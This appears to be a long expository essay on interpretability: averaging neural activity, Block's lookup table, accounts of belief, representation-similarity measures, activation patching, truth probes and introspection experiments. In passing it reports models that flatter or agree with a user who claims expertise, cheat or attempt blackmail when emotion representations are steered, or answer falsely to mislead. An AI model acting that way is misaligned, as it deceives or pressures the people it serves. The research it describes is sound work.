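With a correlation of 0.12 and a signal of 0.3, the mean of 100 units is positive about 80% of the time. An unlimited number of units would raise this only to about 81%, because the brain cannot average out noise that the units share.

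Later measurements suggest that the correlation varies. Ecker, Berens and colleagues (2010), in *Decorrelated neuronal firing in cortical microcircuits*, found an average correlation of only about 0.01 between neighbouring neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake monkeys. The correlation can also change within one animal. Cohen and Maunsell (2009), in *Attention improves performance primarily by reducing interneuronal correlations*, recorded dozens of neurons at once in another visual area. When a monkey attended to a stimulus, the neurons' combined signal became more sensitive to changes in it. More than 80% of that improvement came from lower correlations, and only a small part came from changes in individual neurons.

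The pattern of the correlations also matters. Suppose one group of neurons responds to rightward motion and another to leftward motion. If a shared fluctuation raises the activity of both groups equally, a later stage can remove it by subtracting one group's mean from the other's. If the fluctuation instead raises activity in the first group and lowers it in the second, it looks the same as real rightward motion, so no way of reading the neurons can remove it. Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, showed that only this second kind of noise limits the information in a very large population. Even an amount too small to detect by measuring pairs of neurons can be enough. The brain may therefore weight neurons unequally instead of taking a simple mean, and an average correlation of 0.01 or 0.12 does not by itself determine how accurately it can judge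 the motion.

Later stages also appear to use this pooled activity. In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990), Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed small currents into clusters of motion-sensitive neurons while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards the direction to which the stimulated neurons responded most strongly. Later stages evidently responded to the cluster's activity, but the experiment does not establish that they calculated a simple mean.

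### An average the system uses and one an observer calculates

If a later stage uses the mean of many units, that mean is a physical state of the larger system. For instance, a machine could contain 100 of the two-way switches from the first example, each producing +1 or −1 volts. Wires join their outputs so that the voltage at the junction is the mean, and that voltage drives a motor. If 50 switches are at +1 and 50 at −1, the junction is at 0 volts and the motor stops. That 0 is a state of the machine, although none of its switches is at 0 volts.

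Now imagine 100 separate machines with one switch each and no wires between them. An observer writes down the 100 positions and works out that their mean is 0. The mean is well-defined and correctly calculated, but nothing in any of the machines depends on it. If the observer made a mistake or lost the notes, every machine would carry on as before, whereas a fault at the junction in the wired machine would change what the motor did.

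The individual switches could be in the same positions in both cases. The difference is whether anything in the system responds to their mean. The meaning of von Neumann's bundles of wires also depended on the rest of the machine.

Neuroscientists average activity across neurons and across repeated presentations of a stimulus. The mean activity of 100 neurons during one presentation is available to the brain at that moment, if the right connections exist. Averaging one neuron's responses over 50 presentations makes its typical response easier for experimenters to see, but a monkey making its decision on the twelfth presentation cannot use the neuron's response on the fortieth. Da Costa and colleagues mention averages over repeated presentations as perhaps the closest analogy in neuroscience to the averages in one of their simulations. In the free energy principle, the expected internal state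 is an average over possible internal states that share a boundary state. A single copy is in only one of those states and cannot use the others.

The mean of the 100 sensors is a representation because it follows the signal closely and the later component acts on it. This representation belongs to the whole machine, and the individual sensors represent the signal much less accurately. The mean across the 100 separate machines might also carry information, for example if all their switches responded weakly to the weather. An observer could use that mean to forecast rain, but none of the machines could.

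Whether a tally of a language model's answers is part of a system's state therefore depends on which system we mean. If a program runs a model 100 times, counts 70 yeses and returns yes, the count is stored in the program's memory and determines its output, so it is a state of the larger system made up of the program and the model. None of the runs has access to the count, and each would have given the same answer if the program had never counted. If the program put the count into the prompt for another run, that run could use it. This may be why models described their own answer distributions more faithfully after reading a sample of their answers.

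A single run of a neural network also uses many averages, since its units routinely add up weighted signals from other units. Researchers can measure these sums in one run. An average over 100 runs might resemble one of them, but to find out, researchers would have to look inside a run as well as count the answers.

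## Systems that answer alike but work differently inside

Suppose two systems give each answer with the same probability for every question, in every wording and after every earlier conversation. Running them again could not distinguish them, but they might still work differently inside.

Complete agreement does establish something about internal states. A ticket machine that charges two coins issues a ticket after the second coin but not after the first. Any machine that behaves this way must be in a different state after the first coin than before it. In general, if two histories lead to different future behaviour, they must leave the system in different states. But the behaviour does not show whether the machine records the first coin with a lever, a chip or a clerk hidden inside the case.

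### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used an imaginary machine to argue that behaviour does not determine whether a system is intelligent. His target was the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite, although it is enormous.
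2. An interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence of that conversation.
3. The interrogator replies. The machine keeps only the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one of them, and types its next sentence.

To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine could then hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour, but it only searches a list of prewritten replies. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

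A similar table could imitate reruns of a language model. For every text up to some length, it would store the model's probabilities for the next token. The table and the model would have identical answer distributions, so no vote, average or measure of spread could distinguish them.

### Replies to Block

Nobody could build Block's machine, but he argues that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. An equivalent table for a language model would also be impossible to build, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens.

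That reply protects Block's argument but limits what the argument implies about real systems. A real machine that handles millions of new questions with an ordinary amount of memory cannot be looking up every answer in a complete list, as Block's machine does. It could still be using any of many methods that need less memory.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding this kind of limit to the definition, so that intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in searching. Ned Block answers that this concedes Block's main point, since the new condition concerns the system's internal processes. He adds that human brains may also face such explosions and only postpone them long enough to get by.

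Another objection is that any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block disagrees, because programmers could build a machine that learns and solves problems for itself. He compares his own machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but the person only copies them, so they aren't evidence that the person is brilliant.

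Block thinks a system can be intelligent without working like a human. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information differently. In his view, some internal processes rule out intelligence, but many different ones may produce it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, the example does not show that internal processes matter. The dispute then depends partly on what counts as behaviour. The machine matches a person within the conversations on its list, but a definition could also require it to cope with longer conversations or with events after it was programmed. Block considered both possibilities, pointing out that people cannot converse forever and that someone can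 be intelligent without knowing the latest news.

### What different accounts of belief require

Block's example concerns intelligence in general. Whether complete agreement would settle what two systems believe depends on what a belief is.

On a dispositional account, believing that a train leaves at noon consists in being disposed, among other things, to say so, to reach the station before noon, and to be surprised if the train has already gone. Gilbert Ryle, the account's best-known defender, compared such dispositions to the brittleness of glass, which he took to be the fact that the glass breaks easily, not a hidden state that causes it to break. Two systems with exactly the same dispositions would therefore have the same beliefs. Repeated behaviour would then be enough to establish what a system believes, provided that it covers all the relevant circumstances. A hundred reruns of one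 question reveal only one of the many dispositions that make up a belief.

Block describes a well-known difficulty for this account, which he credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. The behaviour a mental state produces depends on the person's other mental states, so it is hard to define any one of them by behaviour alone. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if they recognise it as ice cream. Similarly, if 100 copies of a system all answer no, they may all believe the answer is no, or they may believe it is yes and want to mislead the questioner.

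Interpretationist accounts start from the whole pattern of a system's behaviour. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, roughly, if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals reliably predicts its behaviour over a wide range of situations. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. For Donald Davidson, a speaker's beliefs are those that a fully informed interpreter would attribute, assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. Answers from copies help fill in the pattern, but asking new questions usually adds more to it than repeating an old one.

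Two interpreters might arrive at different but equally good assignments of beliefs. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but describe the same facts. On this view, only what all the good assignments share would be well defined.

Interpretationism comes close to making behaviour sufficient for having beliefs, but neither Dennett nor Davidson relied on behaviour alone. Dennett's amendment to the definition of intelligence restricts internal processing. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate would behave just as he did, but Davidson denied that it would have thoughts, because it would have no history of using its words for the things they seemed to be about.

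On Jerry Fodor's representational account, to believe that the train leaves at noon is to have an internal representation with that content and to use it in the way characteristic of beliefs, for instance by drawing conclusions from it. Repeated behaviour is not sufficient, because a lookup table could give the same answers without any such representation. But behaviour can still be evidence of one. If a system changes its answers to many related questions after learning of a one-hour delay, the best explanation might be that it stores a representation of the departure time.

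Representationalists also use copies to extend a finding from one system to others. A researcher who finds a representation in one exact copy knows that the others had it at the moment of copying. The same inference does not work for systems that were built separately, even if they give the same answers.

### Finding every set of beliefs that fits

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, Simon McGregor, timorl and Nathaniel Virgo give a mathematical version of an idea like Dennett's. They assume that an observer knows the system's policy, meaning the probability of each action after every possible sequence of inputs and earlier actions. No one could collect enough data to learn these probabilities exactly, because that would take unlimited reruns with every possible sequence. The observer does not look inside the system.

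To assign beliefs, the observer describes an imaginary environment that the system might take itself to be in. This environment responds to the system's actions with new inputs and produces a success signal, which the system need not receive. An assignment is permissible if the system's policy maximizes the probability of at least one success in that environment. Each assignment therefore specifies both beliefs and a goal.

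Suppose that a system receives a single yes-or-no question and always says yes. All of these assignments are permissible:

- It believes that yes is right with probability 0.9, and it succeeds by being right.
- It believes that yes is right with probability 0.6, and it succeeds by being right.
- It believes that yes is wrong with probability 0.9, and it succeeds by being wrong.
- It believes that saying no would destroy any chance of success.

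A belief can always be changed without affecting the behaviour if the goal changes to match. More reruns would not help the observer choose between these combinations of belief and goal, because the observer already knows the policy exactly.

If a system says yes in only 70% of runs and succeeds by being right, the framework would assign it a credence of 0.5, not 0.7, because a random mixture of answers is optimal only when yes and no are equally likely to be right.

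Random behaviour can be uniquely optimal when a system has limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether they have passed the first. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off misses both. Turning off with probability ½ at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best such a driver can do.

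Several assignments can also fit a system that has just received new information. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first move, in which case it enters room X. Otherwise it enters room Y, and it cannot tell which room it is in. Button A would produce another success in room X, and button B would produce a first success in room Y. Only the first success matters, so the system should press B. An observer could say that the system thinks it is probably in X but sees no value in a second success, or that it is certain it is in Y and wants to succeed. McGregor and his co-authors show that both descriptions follow from consistent rules for updating beliefs, although one gives room Y a probability of 10% and the other 100%.

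They see this variety as a strength because they regard the intentional stance as an observer's choice. But the framework does not yet rank the assignments, and some are unhelpful. For example, it always permits an assignment in which a system that never acts at random believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would ruin its chances of success.

### Two networks that compute the same function

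Separately trained neural networks can differ internally in a simple way. Consider a network A that computes the absolute value of a number x, which is x without its minus sign. It has two hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output. One computes max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other computes max(0, −x). The output adds them:

max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

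Network B is the same except that the two hidden units have swapped places. The table shows the activity of units 1 and 2 in each network.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| −2 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Averaging the networks has a different effect depending on what we average.

- **Outputs.** Both networks output |x|, so their average is |x| too.
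- **Input weights.** The weights from the input to the hidden units are 1 and −1 in network A, and −1 and 1 in network B. Both averages are 0. A network with these weights outputs 0 for every input.
- **Hidden activity, unit by unit.** Both averages are |x|/2. They still add up to |x|, but 2 and −2 now produce the same activity, so the sign of x is lost.

Each original network represents the sign of x by activating a different unit for each sign. The network also uses this information, because the active unit determines whether x passes through unchanged or with its sign reversed. The averaged activity contains no information about the sign, although both networks represent it perfectly.

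The numbering of the units is arbitrary, so "the activity of unit 1" has no consistent meaning across separately trained networks. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and training from a random start could produce any of them. Reruns of one network avoid this problem because unit 1 is the same unit every time.

If two networks differ only in the order of their units, a researcher can match each unit in one to its counterpart in the other before averaging. Matching cannot help when the networks divide information among their units differently.

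### Comparing networks without matching their units

An alternative method compares how two networks relate inputs to one another. In network A, 2 and 1 both activate the first unit, while −2 activates the second. Network B has the same pattern of similarities and differences among these inputs, but with the units reversed.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced an index based on this idea, centred kernel alignment or CKA. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs and records the activity in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher calculates

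CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The index runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

For the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the CKA is exactly 1 between networks A and B, but about 0.10 between either network and the averaged activity. By this measure, the swapped networks are therefore equivalent, and averaging has destroyed something.

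CKA also stays the same if we rotate the axes along which we measure activity. Rotating the axes of network A by 45 degrees gives new units with the values x/√2 and |x|/√2. One unit now shows the sign of x by itself, whereas in the original network the sign determined which of two units was active. The distances between the activity patterns for different inputs have not changed, so the CKA is still 1.

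| Quantity | Relabel the units | Rotate the axes | Stretch one axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of unit 1 | can change | can change | can change |
| CKA, or distances between inputs | same | same | can change |
| Canonical correlation analysis, an older index | same | same | same |

Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index that ignores every stretching in the table cannot distinguish between representations once they have as many independent directions as there are test inputs. Stretching also alters the distances between inputs, which tend to be similar across networks trained from different random starts. In their experiments, CKA found the corresponding layers in such networks when earlier indices failed.

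Two networks can have a CKA of 1 and still use their hidden units differently. If another network had the same hidden units as A but subtracted the second from the first, it would output x instead of |x|. Its hidden activity would match A's perfectly, but it would give a different answer for every negative number.

### Whether trained networks become more alike

Many researchers have used these indices to test whether separately trained networks learn similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it describe the same animal, so good image models and good text models might come to represent it in similar ways.

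Their main measure was the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each picture, they found the k other pictures that were most similar to it according to a vision model. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then calculated what share of the neighbours matched. If k is ten and three neighbours match, the overlap for that picture is 0.3.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also matched vision models more closely. The researchers suggest that as a model has to do more tasks, fewer representations can support all of them, which would push capable models towards the same representation.

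In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued that some of this trend came from the measurements. CKA tends to be above zero even for unrelated activity, and it tends to be higher when the networks have many units relative to the number of test inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 32-layer models have 1,024, so larger models have more chances of a high score.

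Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole calculation to see what scores chance would produce. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 pictures with captions. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of vision models in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

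Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of the best score across all layers depends on how many directions a model's activity effectively fills, which differs between models. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared layers at a fixed depth and prepared the data as the original study did, the corrected trend kept its direction. They concluded that convergence in overall distances remains an open question.

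Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of pictures in the test. If researchers add pictures but still look for ten neighbours, those neighbours will be closer together, and the models must agree on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues show that this explains at least part of the fall in overlap that another group found with larger sets. Another study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), distinguishes agreement about relationships from agreement about distances. One of its measures links all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links that two models share. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure provides little evidence independent of neighbour overlap.

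Similarity can also arise without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained weights, and only 0.612 between trained ones, so some of the similarity between trained models may come from their shared design. The trained models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Representations, like votes, can therefore agree because of something the systems share other than the truth.

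Even strong convergence would not show what the shared activity represents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that an index can misidentify a correlation as a representation, and calls for studies of how each system uses its internal states to perform tasks.

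### Several explanations of one network

Researchers can know every weight in a single network and still disagree about how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "either input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse".

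They began by removing parts of the network in every possible combination. In 85 cases, the remaining circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Working in the other direction, the researchers chose two methods of computing XOR and looked for units whose states matched the intermediate steps, even when those states were altered. Both methods passed, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network, so by these standards the network was running both methods, each in several places.

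The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

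These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The networks were also far smaller and simpler than language models. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. Although their networks' weights and activity were completely known, the question "which algorithm does this network run?" had no well-defined answer under the standards they tested. They suggest either adopting stricter standards or accepting several explanations as long as each is useful for prediction and control.

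Researchers who study language models often use a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to describe a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. One feature might respond to percentage signs, and another to adverbs such as "often". Some researchers hoped this list would contain the features the model really uses.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the activity of the same model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if two autoencoders had closely matching versions of it. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. When they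 compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

The language model was identical each time, so the differences came from the tool. Many of the unshared features also had clear explanations, so being easy to interpret does not guarantee that a feature will be found each time. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a complete list of its real parts.

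Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because GPT-2 is a small model and these autoencoders had only 16,384 features each. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller models and autoencoders with fewer features tend to produce more overlap.

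Most features in the newer study reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The stable ones accounted for most of the description of GPT-2's activity, and often responded to phrases or broader meanings. The unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing a set of stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

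The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same directions of activity in every autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders found the same region but represented it with different axes, as in the 45-degree rotation of network A. The choice of axes for these features depends on the random start.

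## Changing one copy and comparing it with another

An experimenter can change something inside one copy, leave another alone and compare their outputs. The difference between the outputs is the effect of the change. Votes and averages cannot reveal this effect because they only summarise what copies do when nobody interferes with them.

### A problem that copies nearly solve

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, explained why such effects are usually hard to measure. Suppose a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course and then takes a test. The effect of the course on this child is

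Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

where Y_t(u) is the score that child u gets after the new course and Y_c(u) is the score the same child would have got after the usual one. Nobody can observe both scores. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference: we cannot observe one unit both with and without a treatment.

One way to address this is to randomly assign many children to the two courses and compare the groups. This estimates the average effect, which may not match the effect on any individual child.

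The other way is to assume that two units would respond identically. Laboratory scientists prepare samples carefully to make this plausible, but they cannot prove it by showing that the samples look alike.

Exact copies make the assumption much safer because, barring hardware faults, they behave identically when they receive the same input and random draws. If an experimenter alters one copy and the outputs then differ, the alteration caused the difference. Reruns of a standard language model on the same text can serve as such copies. The altered and unaltered copies are still two units, so Holland's problem is not fully solved, but the experimenter can first run two unaltered copies to check that they match.

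Researchers who can see a model's probabilities usually compare them between the altered and unaltered copies. If they can see only the answers, they need to run each copy many times. If the answer is yes in 70 of 100 runs of the unaltered copy and 50 of 100 runs of the altered one, the estimated effect is a drop of 20 percentage points in yes answers, with a standard error of about 7 points.

### Transplanting an internal state

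Activation patching alters one run of a system by inserting activations from another. The small absolute-value network, which adds max(0, x) from unit 1 to max(0, −x) from unit 2, illustrates this.

1. Run the network on the input 2 and record the activity of both units. This is the donor run.
2. Run it on the input −3 and record the output, which is 3. This is the control.
3. Run another copy on −3, but replace the activity of unit 1 with the donor's value before the network adds the two units.
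4. Compare the new output with the control's.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2 (donor) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Input −3, unaltered (control) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input −3, unit 1 from the donor | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Input −3, both units from the donor | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Transplanting unit 1 raises the output by 2 when the input is −3. When the input is 5, the same transplant lowers the output from 5 to 2, an effect of −3. The average of these effects is −0.5, which is wrong for both inputs.

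"The effect of unit 1" is therefore well-defined only when the change to the unit, the state in which it is made, and the output being measured are all specified. Renumbering the units would not alter this effect, because the experimenter would still be changing the same unit. A separately trained network, though, might have no matching unit to receive the transplant.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with the language model Llama-2-7B and people's years of birth. They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and read its probabilities for the next digit, which gives the decade. They then calculated an expected decade by averaging the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities.

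Suppose that one prompt names someone born in the 1920s and the other someone born in the 1980s. At the end of the name, one layer of the network holds a state a made up of 4,096 numbers. The researchers picked a direction v, meaning a particular weighted combination of those numbers, and changed the first person's state by

Δa = (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

This replaces the first person's value along v with the second person's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. If the model uses v to track the birth year, its expected decade should move from the 1920s towards the 1980s.

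### Information that a system does not use

The transplant tests whether the network uses a piece of information, which a probe cannot do. A probe is a separate program that researchers train to read information from a network's internal state, so it can show only that the information is present. If the absolute-value network had a third hidden unit that held x but had no connection to the output, a probe could read x from it perfectly. Changing that unit would never affect the answer, however, so the unit would not be a representation of x.

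Emneby and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the direction v. The first was an ordinary probe, which minimises the error in reading the birth year. The second was a probe with a penalty on large weights. For the third, they searched directly for the direction whose transplants worked best. In the table, always guessing the average year would give a reading error of 1. The transplant error is the average squared gap, in decades, between the model's expected decade and the donor's.

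| Choice of direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direct search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Without any transplant, the second error is also 13.7. The direction best for reading the birth year therefore had no measurable effect on the model's answer, and the direction with the largest effect was the worst for reading it.

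The reason is in the formula for a probe's weights. If the state's activity is split into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the birth year, s² is its variance, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose that one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, while another hardly varies at all, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the nearly constant direction. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

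The ordinary probe may also have fitted chance features of the data, because Emneby and colleagues tested it on the same 8,000 prompts they had used to train it. But they found the same pattern in a small network for which they could include every possible input of up to eight symbols. In that network, changes along the ordinary probe's directions produced an error about 110 times larger than changes along the penalised probe's directions.

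Other experiments compare a targeted change with a random one of a similar kind, because any disturbance might affect the output. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports that inserting a state typical of a particular belief changed a model's recommendations to fit that belief, while inserting a random vector barely changed them. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but inserting the state there no longer changed the recommendations.

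A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe's estimates of how settled a model was on its next action had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the actual values. Yet pushing the model's state along a direction associated with an action worked no better than a random push. The paper cautions that this does not show the state is irrelevant, because the researchers tried only certain layers and directions. They also knew of no direction that did work in this model, so they could not check that their method could succeed.

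Transplants could also test for a secret choice. Suppose one copy's text gives its secret number as 8 and another's gives no number. If an experimenter moves the first copy's state into the second, and the second then names 8, the transplanted state must have carried the choice. The model might still never choose a number when nobody supplies one.

### Four standards for a belief

Even a representation that affects the output need not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

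- Accuracy: it is usually right about things the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it fits together logically, so that a model that strongly believes "Paris is in France" strongly disbelieves "Paris is not in France". Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject, from cities to arithmetic.
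- Use: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, in working out what to write.

Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a probe tracks truth, because other properties coincide with truth in most test sets. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also widely believed and easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. On common facts, adding sentences with "not" cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is not enough either, since "most Westerners believe this" may be nearly as coherent as "this is true".

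Their example of a test for use involves a model that advises someone leaving the house in the rain. An experimenter shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence it relied on the belief. The test assumes that the model is trying to give good advice. A model trying to mislead would also need true beliefs, but it would use them differently.

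In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran experiments, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, that bear on several of these standards. They trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and also did well on the other four.

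The same probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so at least one direction tracked truth generally.

But the model did not seem to use that general direction when answering. Pushing the model's state along it slightly reduced performance, whereas pushing along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones. The general direction therefore does better on uniformity and the specific ones do better on use, but no single direction in this study clearly met both standards.

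Researchers can also give a model a new belief by further training and see how it behaves. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that facts implanted this way can behave much like genuine knowledge, although those that contradict basic knowledge of the world are brittle. The standards can be adapted to states other than belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to representations of emotion and finds the strongest evidence for the standard of use, because changing the representations changes how often models flatter, cheat or attempt blackmail. The standard of accuracy has no direct counterpart, since an emotion is not true or false.

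### Asking a model whether its state has changed

Interventions can also test what a model reports about itself, because researchers who know what they changed can check the report against it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity just before it responded to "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. The result is a concept vector, a pattern of activity associated with a concept such as bread.

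Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activity and asked whether it detected one. The experimenters added a concept vector to the model's activity in some runs but not others. The prompt was the same in every run, so the model could not tell from the text whether a vector had been added. A run counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

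Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It reported no injections in 100 unaltered runs, although the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The vectors did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. Random vectors worked less well, producing 9 detections in 100 runs even at a greater strength. In one failure, the reply after an injection of "ocean" was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

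In a second experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the matching concept before the word appeared. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its state before the word appeared.

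In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in its unaltered runs, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9% of coherent replies, respectively. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 75% were "apple". The models seemed to detect that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

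Part of the effect was a tendency to say yes. In 29% of runs at one setting, Qwen also reported feeling as if it had hands, and at many layers it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald still found layers at which it reported its own injections more often than it made either of these other claims.

Training also affects these reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B could not tell altered runs from unaltered ones before it was trained to act as an assistant, and it reported an injection in about 40% of both. After that training, it detected 10.8% of fairly weak injections and gave no false alarms. Suppressing the internal direction associated with refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, so the model had often failed to report a change it could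 detect.

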